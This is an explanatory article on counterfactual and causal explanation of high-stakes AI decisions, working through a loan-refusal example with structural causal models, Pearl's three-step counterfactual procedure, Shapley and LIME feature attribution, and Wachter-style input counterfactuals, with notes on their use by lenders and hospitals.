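# Counterfactual and causal explanation of high-stakes AI decisions

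## A refused loan, causal models and the meaning of a counterfactual

Banks and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan or which patient needs attention first. Many of these models come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a formula to a large number of past cases. The formula can have so many terms that nobody can follow it by reading it. The people affected still want to know why a decision went against them, and so do the doctors, loan officers and regulators who have to answer for it. The research field that tries to supply reasons is called explainable AI.

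Much of that field relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If your income had been higher, you would have got the loan." That sentence can be a claim about a lender's formula or about a person's life, and one claim can be true when the other is false. A very small example is enough to show the difference.

### The loan example as a causal model

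A lender looks at two facts about each applicant, income and expenditure, and approves a loan when income minus expenditure is at least 1, in some unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5 applies. The difference is 0.5, so the lender refuses. The example comes from Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper on recourse, meaning a course of action by which a person can turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. They add one fact about the population: people who earn more also spend more, so that each extra unit of income raises expenditure by a factor *a*. Three equations hold the whole story:

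- income = U₁
- expenditure = *a* × income + U₂
- decision = approve if income − expenditure ≥ 1, otherwise refuse

U₁ and U₂ are unobserved factors, meaning unrecorded influences that differ from person to person. U₂ covers whatever makes one person spend more than another on the same income, such as rent or children. Plečko and colleagues let both factors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the numbers are best read as distances from the population average, and an income of 0 is an average income.

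A structural causal model is a set of equations like these, together with the probabilities of the unobserved factors. Each equation shows how a variable's direct causes and unobserved factor determine its value, and the causation runs only in that direction. Rearranging the second equation to put income on the left would be valid algebra, but the result would imply that people earn more because they spend more.

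A causal graph leaves out the formulas and shows only what directly affects what. Here it has three arrows: from income to expenditure, from income to the decision, and from expenditure to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that the graph contains strictly less information than the equations, since an arrow marks a dependence without giving its form or size. Leaving out a double-headed arrow between income and expenditure also assumes that they have no confounder, a common cause that makes them vary together. A researcher who suspected one, such as an expensive city that pushes up both salaries and rents, would add that arrow.

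### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. The analyst replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value, leaves the other equations unchanged, and removes the arrows pointing into the variable from the graph. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention can be any suitably external causal process, not only a human action, so both a policy and an inheritance could qualify.

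Let *a* be 0.4. Among people whom the lender observes to spend 1, average income is about 0.34, because high spending is evidence of high income. If a compulsory levy instead sets everybody's expenditure to 1, average income stays at 0, because forcing people to spend more doesn't raise their income. From income to expenditure, observing and intervening give the same result. People with an income of 1.5 spend 0.6 on average, whether the lender observes that they earn that much or somebody sets everyone's income to that level. The results agree only because the model has no confounder. If the model included the expensive city, many of those observed to earn 1.5 would be paying city rents, so their spending would overstate the effect of a pay rise on expenditure.

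A counterfactual uses evidence about what actually happened in the case at hand, which neither of these does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Suppose the record shows only that a patient did not recover, and someone asks whether she would have recovered with a drug. Her failure to recover makes it less likely that she had the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system, and both bear on what the drug would have done. If the record also showed that she had taken the drug, the probability that she would have recovered with it would trivially be zero.

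In *The Mathematics of Causal Inference*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a three-step procedure for answering counterfactual questions, such as whether the refused applicant would have been approved with an income of 1.5.

1. **Abduction**, or inferring the unobserved factors from the evidence. The applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, so 0.5 = 0.4 × 1 + U₂, and U₂ is 0.1. This person spends slightly more than income alone would lead one to expect.
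2. **Action**, or making the change. The line "income = U₁" gives way to "income = 1.5".
3. **Prediction**, or recomputing everything downstream with the same unobserved factors. Expenditure becomes 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. Income minus expenditure is 0.8, and the lender refuses again.

The same result holds for any positive *a*, not just 0.4, because the recomputed difference is 1 − 0.5*a*, which is less than 1. The size of the rise that would be enough depends on *a*.

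If everyone's income were 1.5, about 46 percent of people would pass the lender's test, because passing would then require a U₂ of −0.1 or lower. The applicant, whose U₂ is 0.1, would still be refused. Someone who knew only that the applicant earned 1 and was refused could not recover U₂ exactly, and would have to work with a range of values, each with its probability. Pearl's procedure also covers this case, with abduction updating the probabilities of the unobserved factors instead of solving for them. A refusal at an income of 1 rules out any U₂ of −0.4 or below, which lowers the chance of approval at 1.5 from 46 to about 18 percent. The chance of approval at 1.5 is therefore 46 percent, 18 percent or zero, depending on how much the person asking knows about the applicant.

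*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, stresses that within a structural causal model these steps define the counterfactual, rather than merely estimate one that exists independently of them. It also stresses that the answer depends strongly on how the unobserved factors enter the equations. If the applicant habitually spent an extra tenth of income, rather than a fixed extra 0.1, expenditure at an income of 1.5 would be 0.75 instead of 0.7. Whether data could ever show which of these is right is a separate and hard question.

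The action step can also be modelled in more than one way. Pearl's version fixes a variable at a value, while *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) models an applicant's effort as a shift added to the variable's equation, so the variable still depends on its causes. Suppose the applicant raises income to 1.5 and also cancels subscriptions worth 0.1. If expenditure is fixed at 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the lender approves the loan. If expenditure is shifted by −0.1 instead, it still rises with income, to 0.6, so the difference is 0.9 and the lender refuses. The shift seems more realistic for a person trying to save money, since cancelling a subscription does not stop them from spending more when they earn more.

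Abduction also carries the unobserved factors over unchanged, which suits a question about the decision already made. Plečko and colleagues argue that this works less well for a later application. In their example, a student fails an exam, goes to office hours, and retakes the exam two weeks after the first attempt. The student's ability is probably the same, but sleep and stress may have changed.

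### The model and the world

The lender wrote only the last of the three equations in the example, and can compute its output for any pair of numbers. The other two describe how people earn and spend, and anyone who uses them has to infer them from data or assume them. An explanation can therefore be about the model, whose rule its owner normally knows, or about the world that produces the model's inputs.

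An input counterfactual is a changed set of inputs for which the model would have decided differently. It does not describe how the world produces those inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the best-known version, in which a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Its definition requires all other variables to stay constant. For the applicant in the running example, an income of 1.5 with expenditure held at 0.5 gives a difference of 1, so the rule approves the loan.

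A causal counterfactual describes what would have happened to this person if one thing had been different, along with everything that depends on it. The three steps showed that with an income of 1.5, the applicant would have spent more and the lender would still have refused the loan.

Both statements begin "if your income had been 1.5", and both are correct, though they give opposite answers. The two readings agree when the changed input has no effect on the other inputs. For example, if the applicant's expenditure had been 0, income would have stayed at 1, and the lender would have approved the loan on either reading. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proved more generally, in *Algorithmic Recourse*, that changing only the inputs listed in an input counterfactual is sure to produce the full set of inputs it describes if and only if the changed variables have no effects further down the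 causal graph.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their approach, which "does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world". They compare explaining a decision to explaining a belief, which need not be true. For example, someone might trust a person more for being a Capricorn, and it would be accurate to say that this trust depends on the star sign, even if the belief is foolish. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes such explanations as causal "in a narrow causal sense", with the data inputs as causes and the system's decision as the effect. They need not apply to anything outside the computer.

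In medicine the gap can be wider than in lending. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) recalls the finding that image models had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in X-rays, and that the token affected the models' predictions. "Without the token, the prediction would have been different" could well be true of such a model, but it doesn't help anyone understand the patient's lungs. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) explains the gap by the direction of causation. A model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, whereas the true outcome may be a cause of them. For example, a disease causes a shadow on a scan, so editing out the shadow changes the model's diagnosis without changing the disease.

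According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), researchers often overlook this distinction, and the two levels coincide only in artificial settings where the model matches the real process perfectly. The term "counterfactual explanation" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either level. Chou and colleagues reviewed the algorithms that produce counterfactuals for any model and concluded that they lack a causal foundation and yield spurious correlations. This criticism is fair when someone presents the output as advice about the world, but it is too strong as a description of the output itself. That a model decides differently on a changed input is a fact about the model, which anyone with access can check by running it.

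### From closest worlds to equations

Both kinds of counterfactual have a precursor in philosophy. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object such that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but he did not develop the idea, and later empiricists found talk of unrealised possibilities too obscure to build on. David Lewis made it precise in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. He also ruled out reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes. On his account, if the applicant had spent less, their earlier income would have been the same, even though low spenders tend to be low earners, because the past stays as it was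 and a small "miracle" brings about the lower spending.

Pearl's 2000 book replaced Lewis's miracles and closeness with equations. Crossing out one equation and keeping the rest replaces the small miracle, and it can be done without judging which worlds resemble ours. In the following years, the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock used this framework to work out what causal claims mean. Pearl treats the equations as basic descriptions of mechanisms, while Woodward and Hitchcock read each one as a set of counterfactuals. On their reading, the expenditure equation lists what a person would spend at every possible income.

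Wachter and colleagues borrowed a different idea from Lewis, the "closest possible world." They turned it into the smallest change of inputs that flips a decision, but left out the causal laws that govern how one change brings about another. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* credits David Martens and Foster Provost with an earlier use of this general approach. In 2014, they explained a program's document classifications by finding the input data whose absence would have changed the result.

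### Why refused rather than approved

A loan refusal has more causes than anyone could list, including that the applicant applied and that the lender was open for business. A contrast with some alternative outcome, stated or implied, makes "why?" answerable because anything common to both cases can be left out. Chou and colleagues cite Tim Miller's work on how people explain things, which draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, for the finding that people want to know why one event happened instead of another. Automated decisions fit this pattern well, because the model usually has only a few possible outputs and the applicant knows which one they wanted.

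Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on the alternative it is compared with. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. The theft caused her illness if the alternative was leaving the shop with nothing, but not if she would otherwise have bought the same cake. Likewise, the applicant's income of 1 explains the refusal when the alternative is an income of 3, but not when the alternative is 1.5, provided that expenditure is allowed to change with income.

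### Four positions

Those who favour feature attribution would give the applicant a number for each input's contribution to the model's score. This is commonly a Shapley value, the input's average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Wachter and others who favour input counterfactuals would describe a change to the inputs that flips the decision, without making any claim about how a person could bring it about. Defenders of causal counterfactuals want to know what would have followed from a real change in the applicant's life, which requires a causal model. Sceptics would not rely on any of these methods when the stakes are high, and would instead ask for models simple enough to read and for tests of how the decisions turn out.

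## Feature attribution: dividing a score among the inputs

Many models that decide on loans or flag patients first compute a score, such as a probability of default or of death, and then compare it with a cutoff. Feature attribution divides that score among the inputs, so the refused applicant would get one number for income and another for expenditure.

The case for feature attribution is partly practical. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that an explanation method should treat the model as a black box, using only its outputs. The same method then works for any model, including types not yet invented, and people can use it to compare very different models. The shares can also be made to add up to the score, so no part goes unexplained. They cover every input, whereas an input counterfactual mentions only those it changes. This completeness matters in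 US lending, where lenders must by law state the principal reasons for a refusal and, according to the official commentary quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), leave none of them out. Sorting the shares from most to least harmful to the applicant gives a ranked list of candidate reasons.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. It first describes the case in readable terms, such as which words a document contains. It then makes many altered copies, for example by deleting random words, and runs the complex model on each. Finally, it fits a short linear formula to the results, with copies counting more the closer they are to the original. The explanation consists of the weights that the formula gives to each feature. In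 their medical illustration, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu while the absence of fatigue counted against it, and can judge whether to trust the prediction.

A text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on documents it had not seen in training. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The accuracy figure alone did not reveal this reliance. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training documents, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

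LIME has weaknesses that its inventors acknowledge. If the complex model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no short linear formula will describe it faithfully. The user also has to choose how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the original, and has no principled way to do so. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that LIME's usual settings can produce shares that don't add up to the score, or shrink an input's share when its contribution has grown.

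### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee's alternative, SHAP, takes its formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a sum of money fairly among the team members who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the score as the money.

Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and noting how much the expected score changes at each step. The change depends on which inputs are already known, so the formula averages it over every possible order:

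φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the share of input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of the inputs' possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for half.

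According to Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, this is the only formula with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an input that adds nothing to any group gets a share of zero.
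- **Linearity:** if a score is a weighted sum of two models' scores, each share is the same weighted sum of the two models' shares.

Lundberg and Lee prove uniqueness from a slightly different list of properties, including consistency, which requires that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every group. These proofs are a large part of SHAP's appeal, but they apply only after someone has chosen v(S), which the properties do not determine.

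The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of groups doubles with each added input, and 30 inputs give more than a billion groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values by running the model on a sample of groups and fitting a weighted regression.

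### Removing an input from the loan rule

Computing v(S) requires deciding what an applicant would score if, for instance, their expenditure were unknown. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the usual solution is to fill it in with values from other people and average the resulting scores. The average depends on which people are used.

In the loan example, let *a* now be 0.5 instead of 0.4. As before, the averages are 0 and the unobserved factors have a variance of 1. The applicant's expenditure of 0.5 is then what people with an income of 1 spend on average. The score is income minus expenditure, or 0.5, and the average score is 0, so the two shares must add up to 0.5.

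Independent removal replaces the missing input with values from the whole population, while conditional removal uses only people who match the applicant on the known input. People who earn 1 spend 0.5 on average. The average income of people who spend 0.5 is 0.5 times the ratio of the covariance of income and expenditure to the variance of expenditure. The covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, so the average income is 0.5 × (0.5 / 1.25) = 0.2.

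| Known inputs | Expected score, independent removal | Expected score, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Income only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Expenditure only | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Both | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

With independent removal, income raises the expected score from 0 to 1 if it comes first and from −0.5 to 0.5 if it comes second. It adds 1 either way, so its share is +1.0. Expenditure lowers the score by 0.5 in both orders, and its share is −0.5.

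With conditional removal, income adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, which averages to +0.65. Expenditure subtracts 0.3 if it comes first. If it comes second, it changes nothing, because it is exactly the expenditure expected at that income. Its share is the average, −0.15.

Both pairs add up to 0.5 and come from the same formula with the same four properties, but expenditure counts against the applicant more than three times as heavily in one pair as in the other.

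### Which kind of removal is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and, for convenience, approximated it with independent removal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent removal is itself the right definition. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Changing the income entered doesn't change the expenditure entered, even if a real pay rise would change the applicant's spending. Independent removal is therefore the right way to represent an intervention on the model's inputs, and it requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the output.

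Janzing and colleagues also show that conditional removal can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose the lender's score were just income. Learning that the applicant spends 0.5 would still raise the expected score from 0 to 0.2, so expenditure would get a share of 0.1. They support their argument with simulations in which independent removal comes much closer to the true contributions. However, they define the true contribution in a linear model as the coefficient times the input's distance from its average, which is what independent removal is designed to give, so the simulations illustrate their position but can't establish which method is better.

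Defenders of conditional values reply that independent removal tests the model on people who could not exist. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. The loan formula gives a sensible answer for any pair of numbers, but a complex model may behave erratically on combinations that were not in its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this with artificial records of 20 numbers. In each outlier, the first five numbers broke the pattern of the rest, so a correct explanation had to give those five the largest shares. Although the detector being explained found every outlier, independent removal gave a wrong explanation in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds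 with the most. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. With independent removal, the overall share of sex fell to zero, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks. Someone checking for discrimination would want to know that the predictions had hardly changed. The zero correctly reflects that the adjusted network makes almost no direct use of the sex field, but it would mislead anyone who took it as proof that the network treats men and women alike.

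Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and set the top-ranked ones to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked by independent Shapley values. This was nearly guaranteed, because in their linear model an input's independent Shapley value is exactly the change made by setting that input to the average. Their other test is more informative. They simulated how leukaemia patients' cells respond to a drug, with the response depending on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40. A biologist would use such a model only to learn about the disease.

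An independent value describes how the model's score responds when this person's numbers replace other people's. A conditional value describes how the expected score changes as someone learns more about the person. It depends on both the model's formula and the correlations in the population, and it does not show what causes what.

Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which also develops conditional methods, says that the choice "is not a settled matter". A practical drawback of conditional values is that someone must first estimate how all the inputs depend on one another. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated an even cruder version highest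 for clarity, although it draws every missing input separately and so creates more impossible combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version they computed. Readers seem to need at least that information to interpret a value such as +1.0 or +0.65.

### Shapley values from a causal graph

Heskes and colleagues object to both versions because neither reflects how the inputs affect one another in the world. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from the season and the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Independent removal explains the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and the season affects the temperature.

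Their causal Shapley values keep the formula but fill in each missing input with the values it would take if we intervened to set the known inputs. In the loan example, setting income to 1 raises average expenditure to 0.5, so the expected score is 0.5, as with conditional removal. Setting expenditure to 0.5 leaves average income at 0, because expenditure does not affect income, so the expected score is −0.5, as with independent removal. Income adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, +0.75, and expenditure's share is −0.25.

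The method can also split a share into direct and indirect effects. Income contributes +1.0 directly, through the lender's formula, and −0.25 indirectly, because higher earners spend more. Independent values include only direct effects, so income's value is the full +1.0.

Asymmetric Shapley values, a related version, use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Income then always comes first and gets +0.5, while expenditure gets 0, since the applicant spends exactly what their income would predict. This method gives root causes as much credit as possible but lacks the symmetry property. Heskes and colleagues show that adding an arrow of zero strength to the graph can abruptly change the shares. The method is still used in biology, where *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies it to genetic data.

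Causal values are meant to reveal the most about the world, but they are only as accurate as the causal graph. If income and expenditure varied together solely because of a common cause, such as living in an expensive city, intervening on one would leave the other unchanged. The causal shares would then be +1.0 and −0.5, although the data could look exactly the same. Users must supply at least a partial causal order and say which of the remaining correlations come from common causes, but they don't need every equation. Heskes and colleagues expect the results to match human intuition better, but leave confirmation to future user studies.

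Even with a correct graph, these are not causal counterfactuals, because they average over the unobserved factors of the whole population. Pearl's three-step method for computing a counterfactual starts by inferring the applicant's own unobserved factors.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

All the figures so far compare the applicant with an average person, who scores 0. The lender would refuse that person too. Income's share of +1.0 helps explain why the applicant scored above average, but the applicant wants to know why a score of 0.5 was not enough.

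*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) therefore takes its reference point from applicants the lender would accept. Someone with an income of 2 and expenditure of 1 would just pass. Compared with that person, the applicant loses 1 on income and gains 0.5 on expenditure, so low income is the reason for the refusal. Someone with an income of 1 and expenditure of 0 would also just pass. Compared with them, the applicant loses nothing on income and 0.5 on expenditure, so high expenditure is the reason.

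The choice of comparison group also affects explanations in realistic credit models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Choosing those 50 for their similarity to the applicant, rather than at random, changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7 percent.

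One applicant, picked as an extreme case, had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payment was the leading reason by a wide margin, and credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Heavy credit use became the leading reason when the comparison was with similar people, all of whom had also paid late at some point. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretation of the US rules allows comparisons with people who narrowly passed and with all applicants, so a lender has some freedom in which reasons it reports.

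### Use by lenders and hospitals

Attribution is already routine in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 81 percent used some method of explanation. The most popular methods were general rankings of inputs, at 72 percent, and Shapley values, at 64 percent. These figures are two years old, and a new survey was due to close at the end of July 2026 (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026).

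American companies use the method to write refusal notices. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how the lending platform adds up the SHAP values of similar inputs, ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant and takes the reasons from that ranking. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the group treated as a single input, so grouping could also affect which reason comes first. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) argues that its Shapley-based methods do not rely on an approximation of the model and that the company has validated their accuracy empirically. Both companies have a commercial interest in the method, so their accounts are better evidence of how lenders use it than of how well it works.

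In medicine, attribution is common in research papers, but there is less evidence of its use at the bedside. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, guidance from 2026, suggests interpreting a risk model with SHAP, for both whole populations and individual patients, or with LIME, for individual predictions. In a 2025 study, *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, a model gave one intensive care patient an 84 percent risk of dying, and SHAP attributed 0.31 of that score to the ratio of two blood proteins, one of which rises with inflammation. The researchers produced this explanation retrospectively, not during the patient's treatment.

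That seems to be typical. A 2026 systematic review of sepsis models, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found 64 studies that reported explanations, most often using SHAP. These studies usually ranked inputs across all patients, and few connected the results to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did. Choosing a treatment also requires causal knowledge, which the usual SHAP values don't provide. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, another 2026 study, warns readers not to interpret its SHAP values causally. A large share of the score for the protein ratio doesn't mean that lowering the ratio would make the patient safer.

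## Counterfactuals on the model's inputs: what change would flip the decision

An input counterfactual shows a refused applicant what change would have led to an approval, which the applicant would have to work out from a list of shares. In the loan example, the applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 1.5 or spent 0, with the other input unchanged.

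Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) point out in *From What Ifs to Insights* that searching for a change that would flip a decision reverses the usual direction of causal research. A medical researcher chooses the "if", such as taking a drug, and estimates the "then". Someone explaining a loan refusal starts with the "then", an approval, and searches for an "if" that produces it. The researcher can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so usually estimates averages over groups. But the lender can run a changed application through its model and see exactly what the decision would be for that applicant.

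### The case for input counterfactuals

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed the approach for online advertising. Companies do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so they use models to classify web pages. These models can have a vocabulary of tens of thousands to millions of words, so nobody could read a list of what each word contributed. Martens and Provost instead looked for a minimal set of words whose removal would change the page's class. For one page classified as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome" and "enter". "Welcome" makes sense because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age.

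Martens and Provost did not intend the method for credit scoring, where regulators often want lenders to be able to justify every possible decision of a model before using it. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to decisions about people, including loans. They argue that an explanation should help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that none of this requires knowing how the model works inside. A modern neural network can have more than ten million parameters, far more than the seven or so items people can hold in working memory. Lenders also have less reason to resist giving these explanations, because they don't have to reveal their formula or other people's data.

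The argument is strongest when the applicant wants to challenge the decision. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but on Wachter and colleagues' reading it does not oblige a company to say which records mattered most, so someone looking for an error might have to check tens of thousands of items. An applicant who learns that a recorded income of £30,000 led to the refusal can check that figure first. This requires no causal model. Correcting an income that a clerk mistyped does not change the recorded expenditure, so it is right to hold the other inputs constant.

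Input counterfactuals also explain the decision itself, which may depend on more than a single model's score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* gives the example of a lender that approves someone with a fairly high risk of default because the interest rate is high enough to make the loan profitable. An explanation of the default score alone would not show why the lender approved the loan. To find an input counterfactual, the lender changes the inputs, runs the whole system and checks whether the decision changes.

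Wachter and colleagues call counterfactuals a minimal form of explanation, unsuitable where someone needs to understand how a system works in general. They also say that counterfactuals cannot supply the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is fair.

### Wachter's formula

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

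- **x** is the person's actual inputs, and **x′** is a candidate set of changed inputs.
- **f(x′)** is the model's score for the candidate, and **y′** is the score the person needs. The squared difference penalises candidates that miss the target.
- **d(x, x′)** is the distance between the actual and the changed inputs.
- **λ** (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance.

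Training a model adjusts its weights to fit the data. Searching for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs instead, so software that can train a model can usually find counterfactuals too. In practice, the analyst solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

Everything then depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

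d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change to an input therefore counts for less if people vary a lot on that input. In the loan example, where each extra unit of income raises expenditure by 0.4, the MAD is about 0.67 for income and 0.73 for expenditure. Raising income by 0.5 is a distance of 0.74, and cutting expenditure by 0.5 is a distance of 0.69, so the cut in expenditure is the nearest counterfactual by a small margin. When λ is 1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best solution is no change. When λ is 10, the solution is a cut of 0.43, and when λ is 100, it is 0.49, almost the full 0.5.

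If the analyst instead squares the changes without dividing them, the nearest counterfactual raises income by 0.25 and cuts expenditure by 0.25. Squaring penalizes one large change more than two small ones with the same total. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6, because a point of grade average counted the same as a point on the exam, which has a much wider range. With the MAD-weighted distance, grade averages did not change. For one Black student,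 the counterfactual raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and changed the recorded race to "white".

That result shows that the network depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. For example, the white students' counterfactuals did not change their race, even though they came from the same network.

### Irreducible sets of inputs

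The rival definition comes from Martens and Provost, and *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* extends it from words to inputs of any type. An explanation is a set of inputs, E, that meets two conditions:

- **Causal:** C(I′(E)) ≠ c. The system's decision, C, is no longer the original decision, c, when the inputs in E take preset replacement values.
- **Irreducible:** C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E. Replacing only some of the inputs leaves the decision as it was.

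I′(E) stands for the person's record after the replacement. "Causal" refers here only to what happens inside the system.

Wachter's method searches for new values, while this one takes the new values as given and searches for the inputs whose replacement flips the decision. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of replacement values, as it depends on the choice of distance in Wachter's formula. Suppose the replacement values are the population averages, which are 0 for both inputs in the loan example. Replacing income gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, a refusal. Replacing expenditure gives 1 − 0 = 1, an approval, so expenditure is the explanation. Now suppose the values come from someone who would just pass, with an income of 2 and an expenditure of 1. Replacing income gives 1.5, an approval, and replacing expenditure gives 0, a refusal, so income is the explanation. The paper accepts that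 no set of replacement values suits every purpose. It suggests that averages may satisfy a manager who wants to understand a refusal, while the values of similar people who got the loan may be more useful to an applicant who wants advice.

Checking every possible set takes too long when there are many inputs. Martens and Provost therefore start with single words and keep adding to whichever set has moved the score furthest towards a different class. This finds explanations quickly but does not always find the shortest one.

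### Sparse, plausible, diverse and actionable changes

The smallest change is not always useful, so researchers have added requirements such as sparsity, which means changing few inputs. The MAD-weighted distance encourages sparsity, and other methods directly minimise the number of changed inputs.

A plausible counterfactual describes a record that a real person could have. In the law school example, Wachter's search at first produced fractional and negative values for race, and the researchers had to restrict it to the two values in the data. Plausibility is harder to achieve for images, where a similar search produces adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes that people can barely see but that make a model give a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and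 Semenova, 2026) describes earlier methods for tabular data. Some use a generative model to stay close to real cases, some apply explicit rules about what is feasible, and some look for a path through regions with many real people.

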